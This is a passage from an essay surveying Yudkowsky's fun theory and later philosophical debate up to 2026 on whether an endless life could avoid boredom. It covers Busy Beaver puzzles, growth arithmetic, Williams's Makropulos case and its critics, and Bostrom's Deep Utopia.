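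Nobody could find such a machine by running it until it stopped, which is how Yudkowsky had imagined noticing a champion. Researchers have to prove rules about what the machine does and use them to skip ahead. This helps his case, since proving a rule is closer to having an insight than waiting is. Antihydra, a six-state machine that researchers singled out in June 2024, also helps his case, because it shows that a very small machine can involve serious mathematics. To find out whether it halts, they would have to solve a problem like the Collatz conjecture, a famously difficult question about what happens when you repeatedly apply a simple arithmetical rule.

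Most machines are less interesting. When mxdys first applied a new method to 1,534 undecided six-state machines, it settled 113 of them at once. By 30 October 2026, only 608 were left, counting equivalent machines once. A good method turns a hundred problems into one, which is what Yudkowsky meant by learning using up fun.

It is also doubtful that every insight in the series can be learned. bbchallenge's monthly newsletter, *TMBR* (2026), reports a 372-state machine that never halts, although the standard axioms of arithmetic cannot prove this. A 493-state machine also never halts, and even a set theory stronger than the one most mathematicians use cannot prove it. By that stage a mind can get further only by accepting new axioms, and it isn't clear that this counts as learning something.

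Some readers had a more basic complaint. One asked what use solving BB(254) would be, and found an eternity of proving useless theorems more horrifying than endless pleasure. Yudkowsky had said in the post that Peer's life lacked more than novelty, so he did not claim that theorems would be enough.

Another commenter objected that people may one day copy insights directly between brains, and that an insight will then have to be new to everybody, not just to the person having it. Someone could refuse the copy and work the problem out the slow way, but the commenter thought this would be pretending, with no "true victory" in it. The commenter also doubted that the universe contains enough natural problems for everyone, and could not see why solving the *n*th invented puzzle was any better than turning the *n*th table leg.

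The damage from copying depends on how fast Fun Space grows. If ten billion minds share every insight, they use up the supply ten billion times as fast. If Fun Space grows exponentially with the size of a mind, *N*, about 33 more doublings of Fun Space make up for that. If it grows as *N*², each mind has to be 100,000 times larger. The loss of victory is harder to repair, and Yudkowsky came close to conceding it. In *31 Laws of Fun* he wrote that offering people a way round a challenge makes the challenge feel less real, even if they never take it. His remedy was to be careful about which options a good world offers, but a way round would be hard to withhold from people who can read their own brains.

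On invented puzzles, another commenter asked what would count as a natural challenge, since having children is only the one that evolution happened to select. Yudkowsky's theory distinguishes puzzles from table legs because a good puzzle teaches the solver something. The objector could accept this and still ask why anyone should want to learn something useless. That disagreement is about whether learning needs a further purpose, and the size of Fun Space does not affect it.

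### How long could a life keep improving?

*Continuous Improvement* is much gloomier than the essay. It starts from the hedonic treadmill, the human tendency to get used to good fortune. In the best-known studies, lottery winners were not significantly happier than average after a few months or years. Yudkowsky was reluctant to delete the treadmill because doing so seemed to him perilously close to tampering with boredom, so he asked whether a person's life could improve so fast that they never had time to get used to it.

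Yudkowsky first considered raw pleasure. If a brain measures pleasure by the mass of the chemicals it releases, and the best moment of each year has to be 10% better than the last, the chemicals would collapse into a black hole in under 1,200 years. A digital brain could store the amount of pleasure as a number, and an ordinary 64-bit format would last almost 7,500 years before it needed more bits. Yudkowsky did not know whether storing a bigger number would make anyone feel better, but he said that if it would, the problem is solved.

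Hanson was more hopeful. He had pointed out that money invested at 2% grows by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰ in 12,000 years, and when Yudkowsky objected that the observable universe doesn't have that many atoms, Hanson said he knew of no law limiting economic value per atom. Yudkowsky granted that a memory card listing the first 10,000 Busy Beaver machines might be worth more than the rest of the universe, but he doubted that anyone could enjoy it without unlimited computing power. A commenter thought the card was worth close to nothing, because using it to decide whether another machine halts means running a champion machine to learn how long to wait. The commenter guessed that the whole universe could do this for machines with up to about seven states, but the current lower bound on the six-state champion's running time puts even six out of reach.

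Yudkowsky's main calculation assumes that value grows as the cube of brain size and has to rise by 2% a year. Brain size must then grow by about 0.66% a year (a factor of 1.02^(1/3)), which makes it ten times larger about every 350 years. At that rate, it grows by a factor of 10⁸⁰, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, in about 28,000 years.

That figure assumes growth starts from a brain of one atom. A human brain has about 10²⁶ atoms, so only 54 tenfold increases remain, which would take about 19,000 years. Even that is an overestimate, because a mind running at human speed could not collect the atoms in time. In 14,000 years it could reach only the matter within 14,000 light years, perhaps 10⁶⁷ atoms, and by then it would need all of them.

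The result depends on how fast value grows with size. If value grew with the square of a mind's size, the rate that seemed ample in *Complex Novelty*, a mind that started at human size and improved by 2% a year would reach 10⁸⁰ atoms after only about 12,600 years. If value grew exponentially with size, as the essay supposed, the mind could improve by 2% a year by adding a fixed amount every year. However, Yudkowsky had another reason to expect size to grow exponentially. Larger brains lay down larger memories, and the mind needs room to take them in. He had raised this worry in July 2001, but without numbers.

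The outlook is far better if people can be satisfied with growing by a fixed amount each century. A mind that added one human brain's worth of atoms every century would take 10⁵⁶ years to use up 10⁸⁰ atoms. Yudkowsky thought such minds could last until the end of the universe in many versions of cosmology, and could have children. If each mind grows linearly and so does the population, total demand grows as the square of time, while the volume a civilisation can reach at light speed grows as the cube. A commenter pointed out that current physics limits the information in a sphere by its surface area, not its volume. Capacity would then also grow only as the square of time, so the demand might still just fit.

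The argument therefore depends on whether people really need a percentage increase. One commenter argued that they don't, because getting used to things is different from being bored. A bored person is tired of rereading the same book every day, whereas someone who has got used to things receives a new book every day and is no longer excited. Yudkowsky drew nearly the same distinction in *Serious Stories*, saying that someone who found every roast goose as delightful as the last could still want to look for something better. If that is right, people could give up getting used to things but keep their boredom, and most of the case for 2% a year would fail, though the problem of memory would remain.

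Yudkowsky still hoped that physics would turn out to be wrong in some convenient way, but he said he still felt despair too, since losing it "would be faith". He also wondered how much a limit should trouble anyone. He could not picture himself the size of a galaxy, but he wanted to live one more day and expected to want the same tomorrow.

### Boredom as a human value

Yudkowsky treated boredom mostly as an obstacle in the 2002 essay. His later *In Praise of Boredom* counts it, along with sympathy and consciousness, among the three human qualities whose loss would destroy most of the future's value.

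Yudkowsky argued that not every intelligent being would get bored, even though every agent has to divide its time between exploiting the best method it knows and exploring for a better one. His example was a paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Suppose it makes 100 an hour and has 10,000 hours left. Testing a new method takes an hour and has a one in a hundred chance of finding a way to make ten more paperclips an hour. On average the test gains about 1,000 paperclips and loses 100, so it is worth doing. Once the AI has found the easy improvements, the chance falls to one in ten thousand and the average gain to only 10, so the AI stops testing and repeats its best method until the end.

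Yudkowsky imagined aliens with no desire for new experiences, who pick out the best level of their best video game and replay it forever while unconscious machines look for something better. Humans don't want to live like that. Evolution may have given them boredom as a tool for exploring, but they now want new experiences for their own sake.

Fun theory connects here to the complexity of value thesis, which holds that human values have many independent parts. If boredom is one of them, and efficient intelligence does not automatically produce it, an extremely capable AI could still fill the universe with something no human would find worthwhile. Yudkowsky concluded that the designers of a powerful AI must choose its goals very precisely.

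A commenter later objected that boredom is useful to any agent with a large space to search, and that the paperclip maker stops exploring only because it has run out of things to search. Learning how best to spread through a galaxy, for example, would take a very long time. The objection is fair about how long the exploring would last, but the machine would still be exploring to make paperclips, and would stop once exploring no longer helped it make more.

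Hanson, commenting on the original post, asked whether this was "the Eliezer concept of boring, instead of the human concept". He wrote that plenty of people are happy to keep winning in the same way year after year, as long as they keep getting money and status. They may want a new car every year or a promotion every two, but for status rather than to learn anything. Someone replied that Hanson was looking at these people's lives in too little detail, since they don't eat the same meal every day or watch the same film every time they go to the cinema. A commenter on *Complex Novelty* had made a related complaint, asking for some respect for the pleasure of doing things that teach nobody anything, such as carving four legs for a table.

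Yudkowsky had said in the post that he was describing how boredom should work in the long run, and probably not how it works now. So Hanson's observation does not refute him, but it raises a difficulty for the view of morality he had adopted in 2008. If the test is what people would want after careful thought, and some would still want the same pleasures every week, he has no higher standard by which to call them wrong.

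Another commenter suggested dividing the universe equally between people who like endless repetition and people who need ever more complexity. By the arithmetic of *Continuous Improvement*, a mind that grows tenfold every 350 years doubles in about 105, so giving up half the universe would shorten the second group's lives by only about a century. The people who like repetition could live far longer on their half.

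### Pain and stories

Yudkowsky ended the essay by telling authors that they could not write enjoyable stories about daily life after the Singularity. In *Serious Stories* he recalled that this idea had bothered him even when he believed it. He had been thinking of an AI as a safe genie that grants wishes, so any problem could be wished away. He now thought that being unable to imagine a story he wanted to read about such a world should have warned him that he would not want to live there.

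Yudkowsky did not think good lives resemble good stories. The novelist Orson Scott Card says that stories are about people's pain, but few people feel their lives are emptier without mortal danger. Yet a story in which everything goes right is also painful to read, and Yudkowsky wondered whether a life without setbacks would feel the same. It might be enough for people to strive without suffering, or they might edit the unpleasant feeling out of their brains.

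Yudkowsky suspected that great stories are tragedies partly because pain is much easier to produce than pleasure. A torturer can cause far more pain in seconds than anyone can cause pleasure in hours. George Orwell had argued that people can imagine happiness only as relief from effort or pain. In response, Yudkowsky pointed to people born unable to feel pain and said he had never heard that they find a shortage of pleasure intolerable. This is limited evidence, since such people can still be lonely or disappointed.

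The philosopher David Pearce wants to abolish suffering and have people motivated by different degrees of bliss. Yudkowsky thought this was probably feasible but preferred what he called the path of courage. People would make themselves stronger and remove only the kinds of pain that destroy a mind, leaving "broken legs, or even broken hearts, but no broken people". Authors could write stories about that world, and its inhabitants could read ours. In *31 Laws of Fun* he added that fiction cannot follow Pearce's path, so the essay's claim about stories still holds for a world without any pain.

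Yudkowsky admitted that he might prefer the path of courage only because it seemed the smaller change. People who grew up without cancer or slavery would not feel that the world had already changed enough, and they might want to get rid of heartbreak too. He did not know whether there would then be any reason to stop them.

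## Objections and later work, up to 2026

Bernard Williams's "The Makropulos Case" (1973) is harder for Yudkowsky to answer than the ordinary fear of boredom, because it applies even if there is always more to do. In the Karel Čapek play that Williams took as his example, Elina Makropulos is 42 when her father gives her an elixir that stops her ageing. Three hundred years later she is cold and indifferent, and singing and silence are all the same to her. She refuses another dose and dies. Williams thought that everything that could make sense to a woman of her character had already happened to her, and that anyone who lived long enough would end up the same way.

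In his argument, Williams distinguished two kinds of desire. People want a dentist to fix a bad tooth only on the assumption that they will go on living. Other desires, such as the wish to finish a great work, can themselves be a reason to go on living. Williams called these categorical desires and thought they make up a person's character. He held that an endless life is worth choosing only if the same person lives it and it is suitably related to what that person wants now.

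Tanyi and Karlander (2013), in *Immortal Curiosity*, present the result as a dilemma. If Elina's character stays fixed, she will eventually satisfy all her categorical desires and have nothing left to live for. If her character keeps changing, she can escape boredom, but the later lives will have aims that mean nothing to her now, so she has no reason to look forward to them.

A larger Fun Space does not help Elina, because a person can know about all the art, science and pleasure in the world and be unable to care about any of it. Williams described her kind of boredom as a reaction to "the poverty of one's relation to the environment". Beglin, in *Immortality, Boredom, and Standing for Something*, argues that critics miss this when they list everything the world has to offer.

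Yudkowsky had seen part of the problem, which is why he wanted to attach redesigned emotions to his puzzles. New drives would give an immortal new things to live for, which deals with the first half of the dilemma. But they would also change the immortal's character, in Williams's sense of the word, so Yudkowsky still has to answer the second half.

### Would the growing mind want its own future?

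Williams thought a continuing body was enough for identity, so he did not claim that a change of character turns someone into a different person. He asked whether people have any reason to want a future in which they care about different things. Tanyi and Karlander use his later work to fill in his answer. A future desire can give someone a reason now only if they could reach it from their present motives by a "sound deliberative route" (roughly, by thinking it through). Hypnosis, religious conversion and brain surgery do not qualify, so before his conversion on the road to Damascus, Saul had no reason to look forward to life as Paul.

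Rewiring a mind's emotions is a kind of brain surgery, so this rule, read strictly, would forbid Yudkowsky's method. But a person can deliberate first and have the surgery afterwards. Someone who wants to understand mathematics but finds it tedious could decide, for reasons they already have, to be changed so that they enjoy it. In the LessWrong entry *Fun Theory*, enhanced people similarly start with the values people have today, and may remove some, such as bloodlust, that on reflection they wish they did not have.

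A long series of such changes is harder to justify. Each change might make sense to the mind that chooses it, but the original person could see no point in the life of the thousandth version. Tanyi and Karlander distinguish choosing immortality once and for all from choosing at regular intervals to live a bit longer. Yudkowsky's wish for one more day, renewed each day, is the second kind of choice, and someone who chooses this way only has to care about the next version of themselves.

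Williams could still reply with his view that there are things a given person cannot bring themselves to do, and that these incapacities limit how far deliberation can change anyone's character. An autopotent being could remove them, but that might be more like Saul's conversion than an ordinary decision.

Yudkowsky's best defence is probably that part of the mind stays the same. In the 2002 essay, the mind keeps its boredom, anticipation and joy in discovery while the problems change. *In Praise of Boredom* lists valuing other sentient minds among the things nobody should get bored with, which gives the growing mind another lasting commitment.

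Tanyi and Karlander give Williams a similar answer, based on curiosity. They argue that people develop the tools for understanding new knowledge as they go, so nobody can imagine what it would be like to know everything. An immortal could therefore never fully satisfy the desire for knowledge, or even imagine doing so, and could keep this one desire forever without changing character.

However, Tanyi and Karlander recommend "observational" curiosity, the wish to see what will happen next, rather than Yudkowsky's "acquisitive" kind, which makes people master one subject after another. They worry that acquisitive curiosity, over an endless life, would either change people until they had no character left or crowd out everything else they cared about. This is a serious objection to a life of nothing but puzzles, but less so to the life Yudkowsky described in 2009, which also included friends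 and common projects. Observational curiosity has a drawback too, since it only works if somebody is still doing things worth watching. Tanyi and Karlander also concede that a desire might wear out without ever being satisfied, and if that can happen to curiosity, Elina's problem returns.

### Repeatable pleasures and two kinds of boredom

The American philosopher John Martin Fischer thinks Williams judged immortality by an unfair standard. Fischer (2016), in *Dlaczego nieśmiertelność nie jest taka zła*, the Polish translation of a paper from 1994, points out that a mortal life can include long stretches of boredom and even pain and still be well worth living, but Williams wanted an immortal life to contain something that would make boredom unthinkable. Williams also wrote as if an immortal would have to do one thing forever, when they could mix friendship, work, art and sport as people do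 now.

Fischer divides pleasures into self-exhausting and repeatable ones. Someone who is afraid of heights might climb Mount Whitney to prove that they can, be deeply satisfied, and never want to climb again. To illustrate repeatable pleasures, he describes a man named André who loved goose liver. André once found it perfectly cooked in a small Swiss town and stayed three more days to order it every evening. Fischer finds Bach's second partita for solo violin repeatable in the same way. He accepts that even André would tire of goose liver at every meal, but sees no reason why repeatable pleasures should ever stop being enjoyable if they are well spaced.

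If Fischer is right, a finite Fun Space is enough for an endless life, and minds don't need to keep growing as Yudkowsky proposed. Yudkowsky could not easily accept this solution, since he looked down on endless eating and thought evolution explained why people tolerate it. But that explanation doesn't make the pleasure less valuable. A better reason to doubt Fischer is that he extrapolates from a single lifetime, since nobody has listened to Bach for more than a few decades. This is no safer than Yudkowsky's extrapolation from apes to humans.

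Yudkowsky could make more use of Fischer's account of how character changes. A person who thrives in Manhattan may expect to prefer warmth and quiet in old age without thinking it would be better to die first. Fischer says people can value a future in which they have changed, provided the change comes from reflecting on their own experience and not from something like brainwashing. A growing mind could follow the same rule when it decides how to alter itself.

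Bortolotti and Nagasawa (2009), in *Immortality without boredom*, reply differently, drawing on the psychology of boredom. They distinguish situational boredom, which is tedium with a particular repeated experience, from habitual boredom, which is a loss of interest in life as such. Repetition causes situational boredom, but Elina's coldness and withdrawal are signs of habitual boredom, and they argue that the first need not lead to the second. Tanyi and Karlander object that boredom is only a symptom. They say that if Elina has achieved everything she ever wanted, it is at least doubtful that her life still has meaning, and achieving the same things again would make her rather like Sisyphus.

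This reply does little to help Yudkowsky, who wanted to show that life could stay fun. People who are tired of every activity they know, but not of life itself, are not having much fun. The reply would help him only if Fun Space ran out, because people might then still want to live.

### Forgetting

Greene (2017), in *Value in Very Long Lives*, proposes a simpler way to keep an endless life fresh. Greene points out that an experience feels repetitive only to someone who remembers having it before, whereas Williams had assumed that immortals would forget nothing. If immortals instead had memories like ours, which are fairly accurate about the recent past and fade slowly, they could leave a few hundred years between very similar experiences and keep the same character.

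A mind that uses up fun at a rate *r* and forgets it after a time *M* needs a Fun Space of only *rM*, however long it lives. A brain that can hold a century of fun, and forgets everything more than a century old, never runs out of fun and never has to grow. Yudkowsky expected brains to grow exponentially partly because they would need more and more room for memories, and forgetting removes that need too.

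Williams objected to this too. He wrote that one could keep an immortal content at every moment by removing any awareness of other times and possibilities, and that not being bored can be a sign of not noticing enough. That seems right about Peer and his table legs. It is less convincing about ordinary forgetting, since nobody thinks a person is deceived when they enjoy rereading a novel they have mostly forgotten after thirty years. But Greene accepts that his immortals will eventually forget the people they now love. They will also forget what they have learned, so they could have the same stroke of genius many times without getting any further. Accepting this much forgetting means giving up the continual improvement Yudkowsky wanted.

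### Choosing without a deadline

Some philosophers think death matters because it makes time scarce. Samuel Scheffler argued in 2013 that people value things partly because they cannot do everything, and that immortals could not even make decisions as we do. Beglin makes a more cautious claim. He doubts immortality would have to be boring, since immortals might find new ways of caring about things. But he thinks committing to something makes a person's life stand for it, and that endless further commitments would dilute the earlier ones, just as being someone's close friend means less if they have 600 others.

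Greene replies that scarcity does not require death. Immortals might care more about the near future than the distant one, and if they ignored everything more than a thousand years ahead, they would make decisions much like someone with a thousand years to live. He also cites the philosopher Niko Kolodny's observation that small children care intensely about many things, though they hardly understand that they will die.

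Yudkowsky's theory contains another source of scarcity, although he did not present it as one. A growing mind that puts off a fun problem may find it trivial later, so it has to choose even if it will never die. This does not answer Beglin's worry about dilution, because the number of past commitments still increases.

Other defenders of Williams have given up the claim that boredom is inevitable. Gorman argues that some people with unusual psychologies might enjoy immortality, but that nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them. In *When Death Comes Too Late*, Hauskeller (2021) holds that Williams's argument needs only the possibility that people will run out of things to live for. Yudkowsky claimed only that one good kind of endless life is possible, so he could agree with both. The risk is frightening if the choice is irrevocable, but much less so if people can live another century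 and then decide again.

### Which minds can have which fun

Williams and his critics discuss minds like ours, but in *Artificial Fun*, Ziesche and Yampolskiy tried to cover every possible mind. They imagined an infinite table with a row for each mind and a column for each piece of information, with "true" entered wherever that mind would have fun with that information. One extreme is a mind that never has fun, and the other is a mind that enjoys everything, perhaps because it has altered itself so that even washing dishes is a constant delight. Human minds fall in between, and their intelligence, resources, lifespan and the period they live in all limit what they can reach.

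They sorted activities by whether the information is new and whether the mind processes it in a new way:

| | New information | Familiar information |
|---|---|---|
| **New way of processing** | Novelty and process fun: watching a first 3D film | Process fun: seeing a painting again in a different mood |
| **Routine way of processing** | Novelty fun: finding a new beetle by the usual methods | No fun: washing the dishes |

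Ziesche and Yampolskiy used this scheme to answer the fear that nothing will challenge a very intelligent mind. Such a mind might lose some process fun as hard tasks became routine, but they thought it would have more novelty fun than we do because it could access more information. It might also acquire new senses, or move into a body that can swim in the atmosphere of Jupiter.

Ziesche and Yampolskiy's formula makes it too easy to prove that Fun Space is infinite. Read literally, it counts every multiplication problem a mind has never done as fun, which is just the kind of novelty Yudkowsky wanted to exclude. Ziesche and Yampolskiy acknowledge that people find many new things boring, so the formula needs a further condition, and any proof would depend on that condition.

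The table also leaves out time. A mind that learns something becomes a slightly different mind, so an immortal moves from row to row. No single row has to contain infinitely many "true" entries, as long as each new row contains a few that the immortal can reach. But the table cannot show whether the person in the first row has any reason to care about the person in the millionth, which is what Williams asked.

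### Deep Utopia

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) starts from a harder situation than Yudkowsky did. Yudkowsky worried that nobody would need rescuing, whereas Bostrom imagines a "post-instrumental" world in which machines do everything better, so human effort has no practical purpose, and in which people can change their own nature however they like. He asks what people would do all day and what would give their lives meaning.

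Bostrom and Yudkowsky used to agree about boredom. In a 2008 paper cited by Ziesche and Yampolskiy, Bostrom expected posthumans who found their challenges too easy to take on harder ones. His *Deep Utopia* gives more weight to pleasures that involve no challenge. In a passage quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, he allows that a few decades of study might exhaust everything interesting in Shakespeare, but suggests that the 162,330th cup of tea could be as good as earlier ones. That number is one more than the number of table legs Peer has made in Greg Egan's *Permutation City*, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. Tea is a repeatable pleasure in Fischer's sense, and the drinker already likes it, whereas Peer's exoself had to make him like woodwork.

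Astral Codex Ten also describes a utopia in which any science still worth doing needs a particle accelerator the size of the Milky Way and an AI with a brain the size of Jupiter. People there can admire what is already known, but nobody will ask for their help. Yudkowsky would have them grow until they could join in. They would then find the work interesting, but the AI could still do it without them.

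According to Arena Magazine's *A Solved World*, Bostrom considers whether people could find meaning in trying to make the universe more interesting, keeping up their elders' traditions, or receiving a "gift of purpose" from a friend who needs them personally to do something. The gift of purpose is close to Yudkowsky's *EverQuest* example, since in both cases one person's wish gives another something to do. Bostrom's version avoids part of Yudkowsky's difficulty, because a machine can't stand in for the particular person the friend wants. But the friend still has to want it sincerely, and someone who arranged the wish only to be kind might not.

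Bostrom does not choose between these answers. The book is written as a lecture series, and a fictional dean stops the last lecture just before the speaker can reveal the meaning of life. In Overcoming Bias' *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, Hanson quotes a reviewer's complaint that the book surveys possible answers instead of making specific predictions. Bayesian Investor's *Deep Utopia* (2024), a more sympathetic review, says that many critics of utopia are really reporting a failure of imagination. After reading the book's pages on interestingness, the review's author was mainly convinced that he was confused.

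### Would anyone want to live there?

Hanson has a less flattering explanation of why utopias don't appeal to people. Holden Karnofsky, in *Utopia links*, quotes him as saying that people praise peace and fraternity when they think about distant things because it makes them look good, but that they really crave to rise above others. A utopia offers few excuses for conflict, he says, so their loyalty to it is "paper thin".

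If Hanson is right, Yudkowsky's theory leaves out status, which people want very much. However large Fun Space becomes, at most half of any population can rank above the median. More kinds of activity would help a little, since the best chess player need not be the best cook, but people who want everyone's admiration would still compete for a fixed amount of attention.

Karnofsky had sketched two utopias of his own, and readers asked him for fiction showing what life in one might be like. For the more conservative utopia, he suggested television programmes about sport or performance, such as *The Great British Baking Show* and *Ted Lasso*. People in them compete and quarrel, but nobody is short of food or in physical danger. Judging by these programmes, a safe world can have enough rivalry for a story. Karnofsky advised trying several, because nobody will want to live in a world whose people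 they dislike. The more radical utopia has less conflict and was harder to match. He proposed comedies about unusually nice people, such as *Brooklyn Nine-Nine*, and admitted that it takes some mental effort to see any of these programmes as a utopia.
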